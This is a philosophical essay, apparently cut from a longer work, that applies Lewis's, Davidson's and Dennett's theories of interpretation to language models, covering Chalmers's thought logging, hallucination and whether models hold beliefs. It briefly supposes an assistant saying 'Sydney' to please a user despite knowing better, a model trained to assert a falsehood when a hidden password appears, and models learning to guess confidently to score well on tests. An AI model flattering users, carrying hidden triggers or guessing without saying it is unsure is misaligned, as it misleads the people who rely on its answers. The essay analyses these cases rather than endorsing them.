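A method based on Davidson's would start with the sentences Karl believes and work out meanings from them. Lewis doubts that this is adequate, partly because it neglects how people show belief in behaviour other than speech. He would rather work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, treating his speech as just more movement, and then work out the meanings. This is hard to do with a text-only chatbot, because all it does is produce text. The interpreter can treat the appearance of the string "Sydney" as an event with no assumed meaning and ask what beliefs and desires would make it a good thing to produce, but she can check her answer only against more text.

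### How many solutions are left

Lewis accepts that the constraints may leave some things open. He agrees with Quine that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't fix what their parts refer to, so "gavagai" might still apply to rabbits or to rabbit parts. He also accepts that no solution may fit all the constraints perfectly, as with a compulsive thief whose desires are confused, and that different compromises would then give different answers. But he does not accept that two solutions could both fit perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved to him that the constraints found so far allowed this, he would conclude that there were more to find.

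Lewis offers this as a creed, without proof. If an interpreter of the Canberra assistant thought that "it believes Sydney is the capital" and "it wants to please the user" fitted everything equally well, Lewis would first suspect that she had missed a fact in P or a principle of common sense. If the two fitted equally badly, he would accept that there might be no single right answer.

### How the facts fix the attitudes

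Lewis uses the interpreter who knows all the physical facts to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", and says he is not describing a real investigation. He considers the device safe as long as we could also do without it. A real investigator would lack most of the physical facts and might run out of energy, intelligence or memory, but Lewis treats these obstacles as irrelevant to his topic. He assumes that if all the physical facts about two Karls were the same, the two would also believe, desire and mean the same things.

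Byrne therefore denies that Lewis holds the judgement-dependent view, on which the ideal interpreter is an indispensable part of the theory. He illustrates this with a theory he thinks implausible, on which believing that snow is white is just being disposed to produce the string "snow is white". An ideal interpreter who knew all your dispositions could read your beliefs off them, but the theory would be the same without her. Lewis's theory doesn't need the interpreter who knows P either. P and the constraints make it the case that Karl believes rain is coming, whether or not anybody could derive this from them.

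The 1974 paper fits the best-theory version of interpretationism, but Lewis later thought he had conceded too much to Davidson in it. He took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behaviour. On his view, a given belief or desire is the state that typically has, in people, the causes and effects that common sense attributes to it. Elliott argues that philosophers who read the 1974 paper on its own make Lewis sound instead like a behaviourist, for whom having beliefs is just behaving in certain patterns in response to evidence.

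"Typically" matters here because Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, calls his original problem unduly individualistic. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17. In a defective one, the same state no longer has its usual effects, but Lewis says the calculator still has the number in its register, because that is what the state is for in calculators of its kind. Similarly, Karl might believe himself a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other people, even if it doesn't in him.

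A neural network's kind is often harder to identify. Suppose a company trains a model further, and a pattern of activation that used to produce "Canberra" no longer affects its answers. The pattern might still count as a belief about Canberra if the relevant kind includes the original model, but not if it includes only the retrained version. Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind is right, and treats this as another source of indeterminacy. An interpreter who studies one network's weights might therefore also need to know about related networks.

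### Chalmers's version for AI systems

Nobody will ever know P, the full set of physical facts, for a human being, but developers have every weight in their neural networks and can record every activation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls Lewis's project physical interpretation and proposes a computational counterpart, which is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

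The practical goal is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a second system takes in the facts about an AI system and lists its attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log would record the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. He borrows the log's format from Lewis but would allow attitudes other than belief and desire, such as supposing something for the sake of argument. An ideal log would also give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

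A working thought logger would settle the Canberra example. The log might show that, while typing "Sydney", the assistant confidently judged the capital to be Canberra and aimed to agree with the user, or that its judgement had changed.

Chalmers claims that interpretation is "more of a real-life task" for AI systems than it was for Karl, because we can know almost exactly what an AI system is doing and what it would do under other conditions. He suggests that Lewis denied that interpreting Karl was a real-life task largely because nobody has the necessary knowledge of Karl's brain and behaviour. Lewis doesn't give that reason. He asks how P determines what Karl believes, and that question would be the same if everybody had a copy of P. Chalmers's claim about AI doesn't depend on his reading of Lewis, and it seems right. But having the weights is like having part of P, in that it gives an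 interpreter something to apply the constraints to without telling her what the constraints are.

The weights are also only part of P. Some of the facts they leave out matter more than others. The exact charge on each transistor hardly matters, because an interpreter applying Lewis's principles wouldn't use it unless it affected what the network did.

### The environment and the training history

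Many philosophers are externalists about content, meaning they think that what a mental state is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The word "water" refers to H2O when a person on Earth says it and to XYZ when that person's twin says it, though nothing inside the twin's head accounts for the difference.

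The same could happen with networks. Suppose two planets had identical libraries, but each had its own country called Australia and its own city called Canberra. If developers on each planet trained a network in exactly the same way, the two networks would have the same weights. According to an externalist, each network would have beliefs about its own planet's Canberra. An interpreter who had only the weights could not, even in principle, find out which Canberra a network's beliefs were about. An interpreter who may also learn which planet the network came from has only the practical problem of getting that information.

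Chalmers offers three ways to deal with externalism. The interpreter can include facts about the environment in her evidence, though it isn't obvious in advance how to specify them, and some may be unknown. She can restrict herself to narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. Or she can use environmental facts where she has them and rough descriptions where she doesn't, writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

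Lewis had made a similar move himself. In his 1974 version, P describes Karl and whatever reaches him, which might not include the composition of a distant lake. In the 1983 postscripts, he explains that this doesn't matter, because the beliefs in Ao are the ones "in the head" that govern behaviour. He uses the example of Saul Kripke's character Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and thinks it pretty. If Pierre had been the same inside, but people had used "Londres" for Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty. Ao should describe him the same way in both cases, as believing that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty.

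This kind of description is probably enough to predict what an assistant will type next. But someone who wants to know whether the assistant is right about an actual city also has to find out which city the training texts were about.

The interpreter also needs the texts an AI system was trained on to apply charity in Lewis's sense. P includes Karl's past, and Chalmers counts a network's history among the computational facts, but a file of weights doesn't contain the training texts. Suppose the assistant's training data named Canberra as Australia's capital thousands of times and hardly ever named Sydney. A reasonable learner wouldn't change its mind because one user insisted on Sydney, so charity favours the hypothesis that the assistant still believes the capital is Canberra and wants to please the user. If half of the training data had named Sydney, a change of mind would be much more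 reasonable. A developer who kept the data can check how often it named each city, and the only reason someone who downloaded the weights can't is that nobody gave them the data.

### Prompts, tools and other software

A model in use is surrounded by software that the weights don't describe. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a paper on why language models state falsehoods, mentions several examples. Companies that run models usually accompany the user's message with a system prompt, a set of instructions the user often can't see. The input may also include web search results. The temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less probable token, is part of the interface through which people use the model.

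Any of these could change the interpretation of "Sydney". The assistant's operator might have written "Never contradict a customer" in the system prompt, which would give the assistant a reason to say "Sydney" whatever it believed about Australia. Or a search might have returned a page that wrongly named Sydney as the capital, and the assistant could reasonably have changed its belief. An interpreter who knew the weights perfectly but not the prompt or the search would lack the facts that explain the answer.

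Chalmers does not reply separately to this point and hardly needs to, since he counts a system's inputs among the computational facts. The operator can record the prompt, the search results and every token the software picked. The gap is therefore practical, and it is much wider for outsiders than for the company.

An interpreter who recorded everything would still not know where the system ends. Lewis could assume that everyone knew which physical object was Karl. If an assistant keeps notes about a user in a file and reads them before each conversation, the file might be part of its memory or might be more like a diary it consults. Two interpreters could agree on every physical fact about the file, yet one may treat it as memory and attribute a lasting belief to the assistant, while the other may treat it as a diary and say that the assistant learns the same fact afresh each time.

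### Working out what the weights imply

P, the full set of physical facts about Karl, already includes what he would do in other circumstances, so Lewis's interpreter only has to look this up. A network's weights imply what it would do in other circumstances, but someone has to run the network to find out. Testing one prompt is easy, but nobody could test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

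This matters because many attitudes consist partly in what someone would do in situations that never arise. Elliott gives the example of Karl's fear of clowns. Part of having this fear is that Karl would run from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never encounters a clown. Similarly, someone might have trained an assistant to insist on Sydney whenever the prompt contains a certain password. The disposition would be somewhere in the weights, but an interpreter who had never tried the password might not know to look for it.

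Chalmers raises a stricter limit from the halting problem. No single procedure can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a system's attitudes sometimes depended on whether it would stop, an interpreter who followed procedures might be unable to discover them. Chalmers accepts this limit. It would rarely affect an ordinary reply, since a network produces each token in a fixed number of steps and the software normally limits the number of tokens. It could affect an agent that runs indefinitely with no limit on its memory. For a network that reads prompts of limited length, the obstacle is practical, although no computer will ever be large enough to overcome it.

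None of this would be a problem for Lewis's interpreter, who he says could try every complete solution and keep the ones that fit. Chalmers has to settle for a partial log, because a system may have infinitely many attitudes. Anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or pigs can fly, and any other claim could replace "pigs can fly". He suggests logging only the judgements that are active at the moment, only the most significant attitudes, or only those that match a search. A log of active judgements would help with the reply "Sydney", but it would show nothing about the password until somebody typed it.

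### The missing theory

Suppose an interpreter knew a network's weights, training data, prompts and surroundings, and had unlimited computing power. She would still need a theory of which states of the network are beliefs and what those beliefs are about. Philosophers call such a theory a psychosemantics, and Chalmers says nobody has anything close to a complete one.

Chalmers sorts the existing theories by two ideas. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. If a pattern of activation appears when the network receives pictures of cats and rarely otherwise, it represents cats. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. If strengthening the pattern makes the network talk about cats, that is evidence that the pattern represents cats. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception and less well for abstract concepts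 such as democracy, while use often leaves the content indeterminate. Many philosophers now combine the two ideas.

Even with a reliable method for finding concepts, the interpreter would not know what the system believes. Chalmers points out that the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Once she has the whole proposition, she still needs to know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it. Current methods deal mainly with states that resemble beliefs, and it isn't obvious to Chalmers how to extend them to goals. Without goals, half of the explanation of the Canberra assistant would be missing, because the tester's hypotheses differ over what the assistant wants as well as what it believes.

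Chalmers replies that a complete theory is neither obviously possible nor obviously impossible. He expects partial theories, for certain systems or certain attitudes, and thinks AI systems will be a good place to test them. The gap may therefore be practical, because nobody has found the correct theory, or it may be one of principle, because the facts don't determine what a network believes. Experiments with access to models' internals bear on this question, since they can show whether such evidence singles out one interpretation.

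Lewis thought that people already know the missing theory, in the way they know the grammar of their language, and that philosophers only have to spell it out. Elliott notes that Lewis never claimed to have finished doing so. But Lewis did think that common sense contained enough to give almost every human being a set of beliefs and desires. He called this an empirical claim about humans, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for networks. For example, Lewis's principle of truthfulness requires Karl to have beliefs about what his listeners expect of him, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has any such beliefs.

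Chalmers is willing to change the concepts of belief and desire to suit machines. His generalised propositional attitudes don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. He keeps one principle fixed, that a system which desires something tends to do what it believes will bring it about. Changing the concepts makes his project easier to carry out, and the generalised attitudes may well be enough for predicting what a model will do. By Lewis's standard, however, replacing the ordinary concepts with better ones changes the subject, and we could not learn from a log of generalised attitudes whether the assistant believes anything in the ordinary sense.

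### The objection from hallucination

*Language Without Propositions* argues that radical interpretation can't be applied to current language models because they hallucinate, fluently stating falsehoods, often without any sign of doubt. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we can't count a creature as having beliefs unless we can interpret it as largely consistent and right. The paper claims that hallucination is too pervasive for language models to meet this condition, and that Chalmers ignores charity and plays down the problem.

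Chalmers addresses unreliability by noting that people also give many wrong answers. He says that a model that consistently gives the same answer plausibly believes it, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the answer changes with the wording of the prompt, he suggests that the model has no stable belief, or perhaps has a belief that varies with the context. *Language Without Propositions* replies that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs they can justify, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same statistical mechanism.

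The objection works only if most of a model's apparent beliefs are false, and the paper gives no figure to show that they are. It even grants that following statistical patterns often leads to true answers. Most of the beliefs Davidson has in mind are also too obvious to mention. A model that invents a court case is usually still right that courts hear cases, judges decide them and the losing side may appeal. The shared mechanism doesn't prove much either, since a person's true and false beliefs may also come from the same brain processes.

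The paper also recommends Lewis's version of radical interpretation over Davidson's, because Lewis's interpreter can look inside the system, but then tests language models against Davidson's principle of charity. Under Lewis's more forgiving principle, the interpreter should attribute errors that we would have made with the same evidence. *Language Without Propositions* cites the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, which large collections of text repeat more often than the truth. A model that learned from those texts and repeated the myth would be making an understandable mistake.

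This doesn't help with the falsehoods the paper is mainly about, which are invented claims that never appeared in the training data. An interpreter could explain these by what the model wants. The paper reports evidence that post-training encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain, and a model that wants to give an answer but has no belief about the right one would behave this way. But she should not explain every error like this, or she could interpret any system as well informed.

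The paper's other argument concerns edits to stored facts. It reports that De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that named Namibia as the capital of Namibia, so that it answered "Windhoek". The correction also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. The paper concludes that language models have no proper place to store a proposition, and that Chalmers looks for propositions in a middle layer that post-training creates and such edits destabilise.

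That is a mistake about the middle layer. A network's layers are part of its architecture, and pretraining already sets their weights. In the experiment that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and damaged its activations so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a piece at a time and found that, apart from the final step before the output, a middle layer mattered most for recovering that answer. They edited that layer only afterwards, so that the model answered "Rome".

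Chalmers also reports side effects of editing. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower, but it did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". These results count against the idea that a network stores each fact separately, but Lewis never required that. Elliott quotes him as saying that the unit with content is the whole system of beliefs and desires, which may or may not divide into smaller parts. If so, the model can have beliefs about both Windhoek and Moscow even if the two are entangled in the weights. The entanglement is a bigger problem for a thought logger, which has to write one line at a time. After an engineer corrected the line about Namibia, the logger would have to recheck the line about Russia and any others the edit might have changed.

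## Davidson's omniscient interpreter

The objection from hallucination assumes that a believer must be largely right. Davidson first argued for that assumption in "The Method of Truth in Metaphysics" (1977) and developed the argument in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983). There he answers a sceptic who asks why all of a person's beliefs couldn't fit together and still be false. Davidson grants that any single belief may be false but denies that most of them could be. If he is right, a language model that was mostly wrong would have no beliefs.

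### The argument

A charitable interpreter will find that a speaker agrees with her about most things. This doesn't yet show that the speaker is right, since the two of them could be making the same mistakes. Davidson therefore imagines an interpreter who makes no mistakes about the world. His argument has six steps:

1. A speaker believes whatever a fully informed interpreter, using the right method, would conclude that the speaker believes.
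2. Any interpreter who uses the right method will find most of the speaker's beliefs true by the interpreter's own standards.
3. There could be an interpreter who knew everything about the world, and everything that does or would cause the speaker to assent to a sentence.
4. This omniscient interpreter would find most of the speaker's beliefs true by her own standards.
5. Her standards are correct, because she is never wrong about the world.
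6. So most of the speaker's beliefs are true.

The second step follows from how a radical interpreter works. Because she takes K's "Es regnet" to be about the rain that prompts it, K's beliefs about rain come out mostly true. Davidson holds that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. He allows exceptions, since the same animal running past may cause one person to believe that it is a rabbit and another that it is a hare. The interpreter should attribute mistakes where she can best explain them.

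A speaker and an interpreter can also share a mistake and still understand each other, as when both think whales are fish. An omniscient interpreter would say that both are wrong, but she could identify their mistake as one about whales only because they are right about much else, such as that whales are large and live in the sea.

Davidson objects to Quine's account of meaning because it ties meaning to sensory stimulation, which could stay the same even if the outside world were very different. The usual example is a brain in a vat, which receives from a computer all the signals that a normal body would send it. An interpreter using Davidson's method would look for what regularly causes the brain to assent to "There's a rabbit". She would find that the cause is some state of the computer, and might conclude that the brain has a true belief about the computer rather than a false one about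 a rabbit. Most of the brain's beliefs would then be true, though none would be about rabbits.

### Whether a merely possible interpreter is enough

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in "Davidson's Theism?" (1985) that the argument needs an omniscient interpreter who actually exists. *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson’s omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism* (Edward, 2026) explains that, on their view, Davidson's rules would guarantee that most of your beliefs are true if such an interpreter existed and interpreted you. If no such interpreter exists, it is unclear why anything would follow about your beliefs. Similarly, a patient can't conclude that he is healthy from the fact that some possible doctor would declare him healthy, because he might be healthier in the situation where that doctor examines him.

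Anthony Brueckner replied in 1991 that the interpreter can live in another possible world if she knows everything about all possible worlds, including ours. She then interprets the speaker as he actually is. Steven Reynolds (1993) instead adds an interpreter to the speaker's own world, changing as little else as possible. She finds the speaker's beliefs mostly true. The speaker has the same beliefs in the original world, which is almost identical, so they must be mostly true there too. Adding her would falsify a few beliefs, such as the belief that nobody knows everything, but hardly most of them.

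These replies succeed because neither the argument nor either version of interpretationism requires an actual interpreter. The argument depends on the claim that the right method, applied to all the facts about a speaker, attributes mostly true beliefs to that speaker. A sceptic therefore has to challenge the method or deny that an omniscient being could use it.

### Whether an omniscient interpreter would use charity

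Ordinary interpreters need charity because they don't yet know what the speaker believes. Someone who knew everything would already know this and would have nothing to interpret. Edward says that Tim Crane and Vladimir Svoboda made this point in 2004 and proposed that the interpreter knows only the "hard" facts about the physical environment and people's physical properties, and has to work out the "soft" facts about meaning and belief. Davidson's 1983 description is close to this, since he says his interpreter is omniscient about the world and about the causes of the speaker's assent.

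Crane and Svoboda then raise a puzzle about the interpreter's own belief that a cat is on a mat. Davidson can't call this belief a hard fact, because he thinks there is no more to a belief than interpretation can reveal. But they argue that if the interpreter is omniscient, a causal law must connect the cat's position with her belief, and that only hard facts can be connected by a causal law. Davidson could reply that her beliefs only have to be true, and that no law has to guarantee them. His argument concerns what she would conclude about the speaker, which doesn't depend on how she came to know about the cat.

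Another critic, Vermazen, points out that Davidson seems to need definite facts about what the omniscient interpreter believes, although Davidson thinks that what anyone believes is partly indeterminate. He compares this indeterminacy to the choice between Centigrade and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature. If the comparison is sound, two acceptable interpretations of the omniscient interpreter would describe her beliefs differently but agree that they were true, which is all the argument requires.

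It is less clear that she has to find the speaker mostly right. Byrne mentions Simon Blackburn's distinction between a principle of charity, on which interpreters should make as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible, and a principle of humanity, on which they should make the speaker as intelligible as possible. Lewis's more forgiving version of charity is closer to the principle of humanity. On either principle, a prisoner who has grown up in a cell and reads only forged newspapers has many false beliefs about politics, which are easy to explain, and many true ones about walls, food and paper. The principles give different results when all the evidence is misleading. An interpreter who followed the principle of humanity could say that the brain in the vat has false beliefs about rabbits, as the sceptic supposed it might, because anyone who received those signals would form them.

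Kirk Ludwig (1992) showed how a sceptic could accept charity and still reject the argument. This sceptic agrees that interpreters must share most of a speaker's beliefs, and that nothing counts as speech unless someone could interpret it, but argues that if people's beliefs are mostly false, only someone with similar false beliefs could interpret them, so an omniscient being could not. Davidson can't simply assume that an omniscient being could interpret them, because this comes close to assuming that people's beliefs are mostly true. He could answer that, in the simplest cases, beliefs are about their causes, so nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. But then he would be answering the sceptic with the claim about causes, and wouldn't need the omniscient interpreter.

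Byrne raises a related problem about the first step. In a 1994 reply to Fodor and Ernest Lepore, Davidson said he had argued only that radical interpretation of natural languages is possible, not that it must be. Byrne takes this as an empirical claim about human languages, and he can't see how an argument against the sceptic could start from such a claim. The sceptic doubts nearly everything people believe about the world, including what they have learned about languages. Davidson would need to show that every possible speaker is open to interpretation, and Byrne finds no good argument for this.

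The same gap matters for a language model even if nobody is worried about scepticism. An interpreter who can learn any human language from scratch might not be able to interpret a network trained on text in the same way.

### Davidson's later remarks

In "Afterthoughts", a later comment on the 1983 paper, Davidson regretted having called his view a coherence theory. He wrote that coherence is only consistency, and that the important claim was that belief is "intrinsically veridical", meaning that beliefs tend to be true because of the way they get their content. He also agreed with the philosopher Richard Rorty that he had not set out to refute the sceptic. He had tried to describe how communication works, and he thought anyone who accepts the description can dismiss the sceptic. Davidson doesn't mention the omniscient interpreter in these remarks.

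Davidson had already limited his conclusion in 1983. A person can have mostly true beliefs without much knowledge, because some of the true ones may lack good enough reasons. An interpreter also has to presume only that a speaker's beliefs are true on the whole, not that each one is. So a user who accepts Davidson's argument and agrees that an assistant has beliefs still has no guarantee that its next answer is right.

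### Guesses and beliefs

Davidson's argument applies to sentences that a speaker holds true, so the interpreter of a language model must first decide whether the model holds its hallucinations true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

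They ran these tests in May 2025 on models that developers have since replaced, using questions about one researcher's life. The results illustrate a type of question that models get wrong, but they don't measure how often models are wrong in general.

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to pretraining. A model can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but there is no pattern in people's birthdays. They expect a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such arbitrary facts to be at least as high as the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of all the birthday facts.

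Their proof compares producing statements with sorting them. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid examples from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The proof then relates how often the model produces errors (err) to how often it sorts statements wrongly (err_sort):

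err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Both corrections are usually small. For example, there are 364 wrong birthdays for each right one, so |V|/|E| is well under 1 per cent. A model that missorted 10 per cent of birthday statements would produce wrong ones at least about 20 per cent of the time. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and they expect the rate of wrong statements to be higher with real training text.

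The other part of their explanation is that most tests developers use give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", because it has about one chance in 365 of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that models optimised for such tests learn to guess, as students do in exams.

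A student who guesses doesn't believe the answer, and the three different birthdays suggest that DeepSeek-V3 didn't believe its answers either. The interpreter can leave such replies out of the sentences the model holds true, so they aren't evidence that its beliefs are mostly false. But she must also leave out lucky guesses. If a model repeats a falsehood consistently and relies on it in answering other questions, she still has good reason to attribute a false belief.

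### Beliefs about text and beliefs about the world

Suppose a text-only assistant regularly agrees that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The prompt and the training texts cause it to agree, but so does a fact about Australia, since people wrote many of those texts because Canberra is the capital. An interpreter who traces the causes only as far as the texts will say that the assistant has beliefs about texts, while one who traces them back to Australia will say that it has beliefs about Australia. Davidson tells an interpreter to look for the cause she shares with the assistant, but this may not settle which interpretation is right, because she has read similar texts and also lives in the world they describe.

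The assistant could have beliefs about what is true, about what its training texts state, or only about what usually appears in texts of a certain kind. The choice among these affects which of its statements are mistakes.

| What the assistant produces | As a belief about the world | As a belief about what the training texts state | As a belief about what such texts usually contain |
|---|---|---|---|
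| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | True | True | True |
| A myth that most of the texts repeat | False | True | True |
| An invented birthday for a real person | False | False | True, if the belief is only that a date belongs there |

Researchers' definitions of hallucination differ in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but note that others define them as statements with no basis in the training data or the prompt. The myth in the table is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

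If the assistant had beliefs only about what such texts usually contain, its hallucinations would rarely show that it had a false belief. Pretraining adjusts the network to match the frequencies in its training text, so a well-trained network would be mostly right about those frequencies even if its statements about Australia were badly wrong. It would be like the brain in the vat, which is right about the computer and has no beliefs about rabbits. Davidson's conclusion would hold, but it would give a traveller no reason to trust what the assistant says about where Australia's parliament is.

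Models also make mistakes about text that is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and in ten trials it answered either two or three. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as seven.

The interpreter can test whether an assistant distinguishes text from the world by asking what most people say about a popular myth and then what is true. If the assistant reports the myth in its first answer and corrects it in its second, beliefs about what most texts state can't explain both answers. Beliefs about two kinds of text, those that repeat myths and those that debunk them, could also explain the answers. But if the assistant also relies on the correct claim when planning a journey or checking a calculation, this explanation needs a separate belief about each kind of text, and a belief about the world explains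 the answers more simply.

Davidson's argument doesn't settle this choice, because it shows at most that a system's beliefs are mostly true of whatever they are about. Showing that a model is mostly right about the world requires independent grounds for thinking that its beliefs are about the world. If the interpreter can understand the model only by treating most of its apparent beliefs about the world as errors, Davidson would tell her to look for a different interpretation or conclude that the model has no beliefs about the world.

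### Counting true and false beliefs

A high failure rate on a factual test does not show that most of a model's beliefs are false. Suppose an interpreter attributes 10,000 beliefs about the world to a model, and a hard test covers 500 of them. The model gets 70 per cent of the questions wrong, and the interpreter has established that these answers express beliefs rather than guesses. The test has found 350 false beliefs, which is 3.5 per cent of the 10,000.

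That figure is a minimum, because the test provides no direct evidence about the other 9,500 beliefs. If 5 per cent of those are false, the total is 825 false beliefs, or 8.25 per cent. For most of the 10,000 to be false, more than 4,650 of the untested beliefs, or about 49 per cent, would have to be false.

If the tester had drawn the 500 beliefs at random, a failure rate of 70 per cent would be strong evidence that 70 per cent of all 10,000 were false, give or take about four percentage points. But someone who writes a test to compare strong models has a reason to leave out questions that all of them answer correctly, such as whether Australia is larger than a teacup. The interpreter's list would contain a great many such beliefs.

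The calculation assumes that the interpreter can count beliefs, which Davidson says there is no useful way to do. The same beliefs can get very different scores depending on which questions we ask. Suppose someone thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If we only ask them what the capital is, they score zero. If we go through a list of 1,000 cities that includes Sydney and Canberra and ask whether each one is the capital, they are wrong about those two and right about the other 998, which is a score of 99.8 per cent.

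Davidson admits that without a way to count beliefs, the claim that most of a person's beliefs are true has no clear meaning. He prefers to say that there is a presumption in favour of any belief that coheres with a significant mass of others. An interpreter can apply this version to a model without counting its beliefs. A belief that Canberra is the capital fits with beliefs about where the parliament meets, where ambassadors live and why Australians built the city, while an invented birthday fits with very little. But a model can invent a court case with a judge, a date and a quotation, and these details will support one another even though they are all false. Davidson could reply that a few details from one answer are not a significant mass of belief. The interpreter can also check whether the model still gives them when she asks about the case in a new conversation.

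## Dennett's Martian predictor

Davidson's omniscient interpreter knows everything about the world but still has to interpret the speaker. Dennett considers beings who can predict everything people do from physics alone, and so seem to have no need to interpret anyone. If people would not be believers for such beings, then whether someone is a believer might depend on who is watching. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) rejects that conclusion, holding that belief is objective but that an observer can detect it only by using a particular strategy for predicting behaviour.

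### The three stances

That strategy is the intentional stance, and Dennett compares it with two others. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a system is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when he predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner.

A predictor who takes the design stance ignores what the system is made of and assumes that it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, and the predictor then has to go back to physics.

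Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. As a starting rule, Dennett attributes to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion. A chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program can use this stance to predict that it won't take her knight if it would then lose a rook.

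Such predictions are often rough. Nobody can say exactly which shares a trader will buy, but we may be very confident that he won't buy utilities today.

Dennett has to explain why the intentional stance doesn't make everything a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance has to give us predictions that we didn't already have. Dennett says that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. A system believes a given claim if the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief.

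### Nozick's objection

An engineer who fully understands a thermostat does not need to say that it believes the room is cold. Dennett credits Robert Nozick with asking what would follow if beings from Mars understood us equally well. They would see Wall Street as clouds of particles rather than brokers and bids, and could calculate the closing Dow Jones average days in advance. To them, we would apparently not be believers. Whether we are believers would then depend on the observer, and only observers who shared our intellectual limitations would see us as believers.

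Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something that is really there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. They would still miss that he could have moved his fingers in countless other ways, or somebody else could have placed the order, without changing what the market did next. Similarly, Dennett says, to understand an engine you have to realise that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

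The Martians could use physics to work out correctly what would have happened if the broker had moved differently, for example by dialling with his thumb. Each of these movements would be an order for 500 shares, but they may have little in common physically, so physics alone would give the Martians no reason to group them together.

In Dennett's definition, the "most predictive interpretation" is the set of beliefs and desires that predicts best. The Martians' physics predicts the broker better than any such set does, but it includes no beliefs or desires, so it doesn't qualify.

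### The prediction contest

Dennett then has a Martian compete against an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone in her kitchen. From what she says, someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

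The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after a huge calculation. He has to work out, for example, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. As far as he can tell, the Earthling knows none of this. Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to someone without the intentional stance, who couldn't see how the Earthling knew that the human who got out to buy the bottle would get back into the car.

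Dennett admits that the story has a serious flaw. The Martian is competing against the Earthling, so he already treats the Earthling as someone who makes predictions and wants to win. If he can see beliefs and desires in one human, it's unclear why he can't see them in the others. Dennett suggests that the Earthling might have learned Martian and disguised himself as a Martian. But he thinks the flaw is instructive, because beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate have to regard themselves as having beliefs and desires. The Martians might fail to apply these concepts to us, but they couldn't lack them.

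When Dennett gave the paper in Oxford, a member of the audience raised another difficulty. If the Martian's calculations covered the Earthling too, the Martian would have predicted the Earthling's prediction and wouldn't be surprised by it. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a machine with so little information could produce a true sentence about the car.

This reply is too strong. A Martian who could trace every cause would find that the phone call and the car's arrival both depended on events in the caller's brain, so he could explain why this prediction came true. But he would still lack the Earthling's method, which works just as well the next day for another family who come home by bus.

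### When a pattern is real

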